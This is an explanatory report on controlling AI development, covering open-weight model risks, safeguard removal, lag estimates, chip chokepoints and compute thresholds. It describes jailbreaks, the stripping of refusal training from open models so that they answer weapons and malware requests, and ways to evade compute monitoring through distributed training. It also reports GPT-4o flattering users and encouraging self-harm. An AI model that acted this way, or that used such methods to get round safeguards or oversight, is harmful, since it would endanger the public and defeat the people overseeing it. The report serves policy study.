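# Can AI development be controlled, and what can shared awareness and norms do where control fails?

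## What would it mean to control AI development?

Controlling AI development means deciding, by law, agreement or custom, which AI systems people build, how fast, who can access them and how they are used. The debate mostly concerns general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can write, program, analyse data and carry out tasks on a computer. Frontier models are the most capable of these systems at any given time.

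The case for control starts from the harm AI systems could do if people misused them or lost control of them. Over 100 experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with an advisory panel that includes nominees of more than 30 countries. They list cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, and "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. They add that the same ability is often both useful and harmful, since a system that writes working code can also help write malware. Governments therefore face what the report calls an evidence dilemma, because rules made early may be useless or harmful, but the harm may come before there is proof.

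### How a model is made and used

Developers use chips, algorithms and data to make a model. The chips are specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The algorithms are the procedures by which the model learns. The developer collects and cleans the data, which are text, images and other material, much of it from the internet.

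The model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units arranged in layers. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. In the main stage of training, pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples. Whenever the network makes a mistake, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights a little so that the network does better next time. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. The developer then builds the model into a product, often with safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests or let the provider detect and block misuse. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

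Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Running a trained model is called inference, and it takes far less compute (computing power, or the chips that supply it) than training does. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, writes that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes a single cluster of a few GPUs. The weights of the top downloadable models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary external hard drive. The gap in compute has narrowed because newer "reasoning" models work through a problem in many intermediate steps and use more compute per question. Serving millions of customers also takes a great many chips. But running one copy for one user still takes far less compute than training the model.

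A developer can keep a finished model closed, which means the weights stay on its own or a partner's servers and customers only send in requests. Anthropic's Claude and the models behind ChatGPT are closed. A developer can also make a model open-weight by letting anyone download, run and modify the weights, as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have done. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also publish the code and information about the training data. The weights matter most for control because they are enough to run the model.

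A rival can also gain some of a closed model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have improved capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can help others catch up, but it cannot by itself advance the frontier because it needs an existing teacher.

### Four aims that go by one name

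People who argue about whether AI can be controlled often mean different things by "control". Someone who says control has failed may mean that dangerous models exist, that they arrived too soon, that too many people have them, or that people misuse them.

The most demanding aim is prevention, which means that nobody makes a model with a given ability. Barnett describes a regime that would attempt this. States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that helps people get around the limit, and verify one another's compliance. He would have governments act before training because a state that deletes a dangerous model may be unable to prove to its rivals that it kept no copy.

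Pacing means slowing frontier development, without ending it, to gain time for safety research or for laws to catch up. The best-known call for a slowdown is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Governments can also steer development while it continues, for example by requiring developers to use particular safety techniques in training. Barnett argues that slowing, steering and halting AI require largely the same tools, since all three depend on knowing who is training what on which chips. If he is right, a government that wants to be highly confident that developers are complying with a modest slowdown has to build most of what it would need to enforce a ban.

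A government may instead accept that somebody will have a capability and try to limit proliferation, the spread of that capability to more actors. The means include keeping model weights closed, guarding them against theft, blocking distillation and restricting chip sales. These efforts can succeed to varying degrees, but their success is usually temporary. Open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

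The fourth aim is to regulate how AI is used. The provider of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and suspend accounts. With an open-weight model, the user has the file, can remove the safeguards and can run it unmonitored, so the law has to apply to the user directly. Adaptation, which falls outside these four aims, means reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure against attack.

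These aims can succeed or fail separately. A country could do nothing to slow development and still police misuse well. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no one can contain that model, but it may still be possible to prevent the next, stronger one from being built.

### The claim that control is impossible

The best-known statement that none of this can work predates today's AI systems. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity. He expected that an intelligence greater than ours would design still greater ones, on ever shorter timescales, and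 that human forecasts would stop being useful.

Vinge allowed that it might never happen, because machine minds might be impossible, as some philosophers held, or because brains might be so much more powerful than computers that hardware progress would level off first. But he thought that if it could happen, it would, even if every government understood the danger and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that the competitive advantage of every advance in automation, "economic, military, even artistic", is so compelling that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He applied this to "customs" as well as laws, so his claim covers informal restraint among researchers as well as legislation.

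Vinge made the argument in a few lines and did not set out its premises. It seems to need four.

*The advantage is very large.* The gain from having the technology must outweigh any legal penalty and any fear the technology inspires. Vinge saw such an advantage in every advance in automation, so people could arrive at a superhuman machine through a series of individually profitable steps, without ever deciding to build one. He also argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman system safe would make it less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the unrestricted one.

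*Many actors can build it.* There has to be a "someone else" with the money, skill and equipment to do it. If only two or three organisations in the world could do the work, a ban would need to bind only those.

*Nobody can detect violations.* Vinge did not state this assumption, but his argument depends on it. Suppose each government would give up the technology if it could be sure the others had. They can make a deal if they can inspect one another, but none of them can trust it if a secret project looks like an ordinary data centre or shows no visible signs.

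*No actor will hold back unless all do.* On this premise, each actor would rather race than be the only one to stop, even if all of them would be safer stopping together. In *Paths Untaken*, Matthijs Maas (2022) describes a common form of the worry, that persuading careful developers to wait just leaves development to less scrupulous ones. Maas defines restraint as deciding to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. People tend to doubt that one state would choose restraint alone, because the technology's advantages are so strong. They also doubt that states could choose it together, because bans on fast-moving technologies with both civilian and military uses are hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce. Maas thinks these doubts are too pessimistic, given how many promising technologies states have abandoned.

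Even if all four premises are true, they show only that someone else will get there first, not when they will get there or what they will do with the technology. Vinge himself wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and can make things happen in ways that are less harmful than others. He argued that the technology could not be prevented, but said little about whether people could control its pace or govern its use.

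### Joy's relinquishment and Kurzweil's reply

Seven years later, the computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in the *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) that people could and should give up some technologies. He wrote about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included superhuman machine intelligence. He thought these differed from nuclear weapons because their products can copy themselves, so one mistake or attack may multiply, and because small groups could use them without rare materials or large facilities. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

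Joy proposed relinquishment, in which people would hold back the most dangerous technologies by choosing not to seek some of the knowledge behind them. He reached this remedy by ruling out two others. Escape into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might well follow those who left. Defensive shields would come too late, and building them would be about as dangerous as the technologies they guard against.

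He accepted many of the reasons control looks hopeless. He wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining and can be copied freely, and that commercial rewards drive the work. But he drew the opposite conclusion to Vinge's, that because an idea can't be taken back once it spreads, people should act before it does. He was encouraged by the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. He thought checking compliance would be difficult but possible. It would take inspection on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy and commercial secrecy, and scientists and engineers who followed a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and had the courage to report colleagues who broke it.

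The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied within the year. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real and said he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. They differed on "the granularity of relinquishment". Kurzweil thought giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology was unworkable, because the field grows out of an industry-wide trend towards smaller parts and has no single project to cancel. He argued that giving it up would mean telling cancer patients that research on their treatments had stopped, and would be "economic suicide" for any company or nation that tried it. He also expected the work to continue underground, where only the least responsible people would do it.

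Kurzweil favoured giving up narrow areas of technology. He cited a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that researchers should not build machines able to replicate themselves in the natural environment. He wanted regulators, police surveillance and technical defences alongside these limits, and pointed to computer viruses as a threat that defenders had kept to a nuisance. Joy had dismissed such defences for the new technologies, so the two men disagreed about these as well as about how much to give up.

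The philosopher Max More put the objection more harshly in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He noted that nuclear weapons had spread even though they are fairly easy to detect, and asked how anyone could stop "all companies, all governments, all hidden groups". He considered voluntary relinquishment a fantasy and enforced relinquishment a "frightening dystopia".

Kurzweil (2023) extended his view to modern AI in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, a response to the pause letter. He called the letter's criterion, "more powerful than GPT-4", too vague to be practical, and warned that those who paused might fall far behind those who did not. He thought more tailored measures could address the signers' concerns.

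### Norms and common knowledge

Joy's oath for engineers and Vinge's "customs" are both norms. A norm is a shared expectation about what members of a group should do, which they uphold by approval and disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an influential account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which people follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and expect that others think they should. If either expectation is missing, people have less reason to comply.

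A law has a text and an effective date, officials can punish those who break it, and a legislature can repeal it. Nobody can repeal a norm or simply enact one, although norms sometimes change fast, as the one about smoking in public did. Norms can also rest on a mistaken belief about what other people think. All the landlords interviewed for one study in the early 1970s were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be.

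The landlords didn't know one another's views. Philosophers distinguish what everyone knows from common knowledge, in which everyone knows a thing, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this with a class whose instructor is going to be late. Every student has heard this, but each may think she is the only one. When one of them says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know, and that they know she does.

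Whether people ever have common knowledge in this endless sense is disputed. *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, a philosophy paper, warns against confusing it with public information, which is merely openly available to everyone involved. Even this looser idea shows why awareness matters to the premise that no actor will hold back unless all do. Two governments may each privately fear a technology and be willing to slow down if the other did. If neither knows this about the other, both press on, and from outside they look like governments that are not afraid.

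## What control is lost once a model's weights are public?

While a model's weights are private, its provider can monitor how people use it, block particular users, fix it and withdraw it. Once the weights are published, the provider loses these powers over every copy that someone else holds, and it cannot undo the publication.

### What the provider of a closed model can do

Every request to a closed model passes through its provider's servers, so the provider can check who its customers are and suspend accounts. It can also run classifiers, smaller programs that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse and block the suspicious ones.

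Safeguards on closed models fail too. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of general-purpose jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can patch their models, and every customer then gets the repaired version.

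A provider can also withdraw a model that only it hosts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored the previous one. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded more than three million times a month. If evaluators had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have removed the copies already on their machines.

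A developer that publishes a model's weights can still control use of its own service. Z.ai, the Beijing company that published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, can monitor and filter what customers do on its servers, but it can't see what people do with copies they run on their own machines. Developers sometimes publish filters along with the weights, and careful businesses may use them, but anyone can leave them off. A website that distributes models can take a file down, which makes the model harder to find, but people who already have it can still share it.

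Licences are weak for the same reason. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people in China allegedly used its models for military purposes, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank.

### How easily users remove safeguards

The only safeguard released with a model's weights is its training to refuse harmful requests. This training is stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned, so anyone with the file can alter it.

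In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested how hard it is to remove the safeguards from public models. Financial Times journalists used free software to remove them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to the newspaper's account in the Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused. Other altered models in the tests responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and child sexual abuse.

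Most people who want such a model can download one that someone else has already altered. The software's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that this is a known problem for all open models and that it evaluates its models before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it withholds any version it judges could pose a catastrophic risk, unless it can reduce the danger enough. The newspaper's test shows how easily refusals can be removed, but not how much practical help the altered models gave, which depends on the original model's knowledge.

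Some developers release models with few safeguards for users to remove. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking tests on it. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the model refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose. But it refused none of ten tasks in building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Those tasks had no openly malicious framing and resemble security professionals' everyday work. CAISI treats these figures as a minimum for how often the model can be made to comply, because it tried only to persuade the model with prompts and did not alter the weights.

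### Can developers build safeguards that last?

Researchers have tried to make models that resist this kind of tampering, and Casper and colleagues review the results. They mostly discuss tampering by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, in steps that each use a small batch.

One approach is to train the model so that later fine-tuning has less effect. Papers that propose such defences often report that they survive thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack them, even the best last only several hundred steps. This is partly because designers train their defences against a narrow set of attacks, and an attacker can choose a different one. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. Defences have also been hard to compare because each paper used its own attacks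 and measures. To make comparison easier, *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models with a common set of nine attacks.

Filtering the training data has worked better. The developer removes dangerous material before pre-training so that the model never learns it, since knowledge is hard to remove later. Anyone who wants to misuse the model must first teach it the missing subject. Filtered models have withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. In one project, filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

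Filtering has limits too:

- It seems to work when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering. It does little to instil lasting habits, such as refusing harmful requests.
- The filter in that inexpensive project also threw out many harmless documents. Another team tried filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective.
- A model can use what it has never learned. Researchers gave a model that knew nothing about biological threats a relevant textbook passage or scientific paper, and it answered questions on the subject well.
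- Thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The real obstacle for an attacker may be finding the right training data, and nobody knows how large an obstacle that is.

Hacking is a particularly hard case for filtering, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data because it planned to publish the weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on unfiltered data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% three months earlier. By Moonshot's figures, the filter removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

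Moonshot also measured a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, at 85.7%. Someone who found K3.1 Pro too limited could use V4.1-Flash instead. Even an effective filter would protect the public only if every developer of comparable open-weight models used one.

### How long a capability stays closed

If nobody can recall an open-weight model or reliably limit what people do with it, a lot depends on the lag between the first closed model at a given level of ability and the first open-weight model that matches it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this lag for hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

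AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suit a person with a technical background but little security experience, and eight usually take an expert with more than ten years in the field. The other 44 fall in between. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months before it. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

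The second test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attacker had to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

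AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind. Its unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025 had put the lag at 6 to 10 months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so real costs may differ.

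AISI lists several limits to the study. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the study probably underrates them slightly. AISI puts less weight on the network attack results than on the narrow task results because it had few network simulations, and because a model that stalls in one may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the results cover only hacking. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The study can't show how soon open-weight models will match them.

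Within weeks, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on the same 32-step attack, and the model completed it in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot published the weights soon afterwards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 on a separate test of building exploits but remained far behind the leading American models.

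### Why estimates of the lag differ

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the lag across many subjects. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into a single score. Epoch AI has since built a similar index for hacking, and its *Open-weight models* summarises the results. The table shows Epoch AI's figures alongside those from AISI, CAISI and a separate 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks.

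| Estimate | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro) | 4–7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability (GLM-5.2) | about 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2) | about 4 |
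| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. Scores are uncertain, so in May Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamplings of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under this generous rule, the lag was four months. It grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's.

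The measured lag also depends on whether the test is public or private. Developers can train on the questions in a public benchmark, or on very similar ones, by accident or on purpose, whereas only the testers hold the questions in a private one. In CAISI's results for a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private CAISI test that involves rewriting a program in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. The gap may be wider on the private test partly because programming and science questions require different skills. But the analysis of 17 benchmarks found the same pattern over many tests, and Epoch AI agrees that its own index probably understates the lag for this reason. The private-benchmark figure of 8 to 10 months is probably the better guide for work that resembles no published test.

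It is less clear whether the lag is longer for hacking than for other abilities. Epoch's figures suggest it is, and CAISI's suggest the opposite. Epoch and CAISI used different tests and models, and a difference of two months is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

The lag also changes whenever someone publishes a strong model. It vanished for a while in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 scored level with the best closed model on Epoch's index. These estimates all measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight model, but nobody can yet measure how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. They also leave out models that companies have built but not released, so open-weight models are even further behind the strongest model in existence.

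A lag measured in months does not show how dangerous the open-weight models are. Soon after Kimi K3 appeared, Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* said that China's open models did not seem capable enough to do much damage yet. But by October, Epoch AI had reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, at about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them.

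The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research measured models' hacking ability by the length of the tasks they can complete, in hours of human work. It found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models were also about 5.7 months behind closed ones. If both figures are right, the best open models can complete hacking tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

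### Leaks, theft, distillation and independent work

A developer that keeps its weights private can still lose control of the capability. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on an online forum, and copies reached people Meta had not approved. That July, Meta openly published the next version, Llama 2.

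A thief may not publish a stolen model. A government that stole a rival's model, for example, would probably keep it secret, because publishing it would give it to everyone else too. One more actor would then have the model, no provider would be monitoring its use, and the owner might never find out. Some researchers have suggested splitting a model between the user's device and the developer's servers, so that no user holds all of it. Casper and colleagues note that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small, and that nobody knows how well splitting would work for large models.

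A developer can distill a model without breaking in, by training its own model on answers that any customer can get. The provider can look for and close accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests, but the requests may look like ordinary use. White House officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot had not publicly responded, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, and Semafor reports that some experts doubted the accusation.

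In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude to some extent, but that this explains only part of what K3 can do and much of the rest comes from its size. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers in a model, chiefly its weights), making it the largest open model so far. Its preliminary score on Epoch's index also fell exactly on the trend of earlier Chinese models. Mowshowitz is an outsider, but if he is roughly right, Moonshot would still reach this level of capability, only later, even if American companies blocked all distillation.

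Independent development is the hardest route to close. Even if a company guards its weights and customer accounts perfectly, a competitor with enough chips, data and skilled people can still train a comparable model.

### What people gain from open weights

The features that make open-weight models hard to control are also why people want them. A hospital or law firm can run a model on its own machines without sending confidential records to an outside company. UK AISI lists this among the benefits, along with lower cost and the freedom to adapt a model to a particular task. A business can also depend on the model without the risk that someone else will change or withdraw it.

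Access to weights also helps safety researchers, who can study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. AISI's team for this work relies on it, and Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers examine a model close to the frontier. Security teams use open models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital takes longer to adapt.

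With open weights, users also don't have to rely on a single supplier. Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run short of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could offer the model on their own servers. The same week, a group of companies that soon grew to 50 and included OpenAI, Google and Nvidia urged the US government not to place sweeping restrictions on downloadable models.

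The size of the economic benefit is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models and had to infer the models' value from research on open-source software and open science. The benefits of privacy and independence don't depend on those estimates, but not every model has to be open to provide them. A hospital that wants to keep its records private may be well served by an open model a year behind the frontier.

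### Hardware as a remaining limit

People who download a large model still need hardware to run it. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, and running it takes a server with several powerful GPUs, so Digital Trends expects cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer it at scale. Most other users will therefore reach it through a hosting company, which can monitor requests and close accounts much as the provider of a closed model does. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* proposes legal duties for these companies. It also proposes testing how well a model's safeguards resist removal before the model is published.

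This limit weakens as smaller models improve. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. People can often run models with last year's frontier abilities at home, where there is no host to regulate, but they need a willing host or a supply of advanced chips to run this year's frontier models.

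## Which inputs to AI development can still be controlled?

Hardware only weakly limits who can run a published model, but it limits who can train a new one much more. Governments that want to control AI development therefore look for a chokepoint, a step controlled by so few actors that officials can enforce rules there. Developers need chips, algorithms, data and skilled people, and chips come closest to being a chokepoint.

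### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

A chip is a physical object that its owner can't copy. A factory has to make it, a carrier has to ship it, and someone has to house, power and cool it, so officials have several chances to count it. Barnett writes that a small number of plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that they rely on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, so he thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon do without these plants.

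Most of the world's AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres. The United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters and China about 15%, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

Ideas are much harder to contain, because researchers publish them and take them along when they change jobs. Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict some AI research to hold development back for more than a few months. He suggests tracking the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly about their work. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and tracking people would achieve much less once AI systems can do the research themselves.

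Data is hard to restrict because so much of it is on the public internet, which Chinese companies can use as freely as American ones. The exception is data from closed models, whose providers can try to block distillation. People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that such safeguards had slowed both companies, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One of these people said that Moonshot had responded by distilling models from Google and Meta, so blocking distillation works poorly unless every leading provider does it.

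None of these controls can restrict weights that have already been published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints.

### Thresholds on training compute

Training is easier to restrict than inference because it takes thousands of times as many chips. Inspectors can concentrate on large data centres to catch a forbidden training run, but they would have to watch every small cluster in the world to catch people running a forbidden model.

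Laws and proposals usually measure training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵.

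Proposals for international agreements differ far more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which would ban training above a set level. These levels range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The lowest, in an agreement that Barnett helped draft, would forbid repeating the training run for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from 2024.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no existing law provides an independent technical way to check the figures developers report. The thresholds also exclude inference. A developer can make up for less training by letting a model reason for longer or try a question many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it makes repeated attempts. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations would fall below every threshold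 now in law.

### Barnett's fifteen pathways

In August 2026 Barnett asked whether major governments could still restrict frontier AI development enough if they one day concluded that taking it further was too dangerous. As his standard, he used the regime described earlier, which is built around a ban on large training runs. He found 15 ways such a regime could become much harder or impossible, and rated how easily governments could reverse each one.

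| Group | Pathway | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | They cannot track existing chips | Difficult |
| Hardware | They cannot track new chip production | Difficult |
| Hardware | Developers get round the monitoring of chips | Reversible |
| Thresholds | Distributed training | Difficult |
| Thresholds | Continued algorithmic progress | Almost impossible |
| Thresholds | New methods of building AI, and more use of inference | Almost impossible |
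| Thresholds | Restrictions on research fail | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Someone releases such a model | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Someone releases a model that can survive and spread on its own | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society depends on AI, or the public supports it | Difficult |
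| Politics | AI companies gain influence | Reversible |
| Politics | States refuse international inspection | Reversible |
| Politics | Nobody deters or punishes violations | Reversible |
| Politics | Geopolitical changes, such as war or more rival powers | Difficult |

All five pathways that he rates almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge or software. Three of the four reversible ones are political. The ratings are his own judgements. He doesn't say how many untracked chips would be too many, because he thinks nobody knows. Some pathways make others worse. For example, the more chips governments lose track of, the easier it is to train a model outside the monitored data centres.

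Barnett's institute favours halting frontier development, and this affects what he counts as failure. His regime has to stop a dangerous model from appearing anywhere, so a modest number of hidden chips could defeat it. A government that only wanted to slow its own companies, or hold them liable for harm, could tolerate many more hidden chips. Barnett accepts that his measures matter less to governments that would settle for lower assurance.

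He also argues that governments should act early because they may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. That argument would apply at almost any time, so its strength depends on how small a burden the early steps impose. The steps he lists include tracking chips, keeping the supply chain in few hands, developing ways to monitor data centres and requiring companies to report what their models can do. He notes that none of these would halt development.

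The regime concentrates on training partly because nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Developers normally train a frontier model as many copies spread over many chips and save the weights repeatedly along the way, so inspectors would have to account for all of these copies. Even tamper-proof logs might not be enough, since someone with access to the hardware can sometimes recover weights from physical traces such as power use, and the developer has the most access. Barnett concludes that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments should at least monitor its developer's inference from then on, but that even this may come too late if someone has already taken a copy.

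### Training across many small clusters

In an ordinary training run, thousands of chips in one place constantly exchange results over fast connections. In distributed training, separate clusters each do part of the work and exchange results less often, over slower links. A developer could therefore split a large run across clusters that are each too small for the authorities to monitor.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calculates what the hardware for distributed training would cost if each cluster were too small to meet any proposed registration requirement. Someone could exceed 10²⁴ operations with $1.6 million of hardware, 10²⁵ with $31 million and 10²⁶ with $3.8 billion. The cheapest arrangement uses 34 clusters of 16 chips for 10²⁵ and 4,706 clusters of the same size for 10²⁶.

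The last tenfold increase in compute therefore raises the cost about 120-fold. A company or a well-funded criminal group could afford to evade a 10²⁵ threshold, and might be able to hide 34 small clusters. Evading a 10²⁶ threshold this way would probably take a state or a very large company, and thousands of sites would be much harder to hide. So distributed training is a more serious problem for the low thresholds Barnett's colleagues want than for higher ones.

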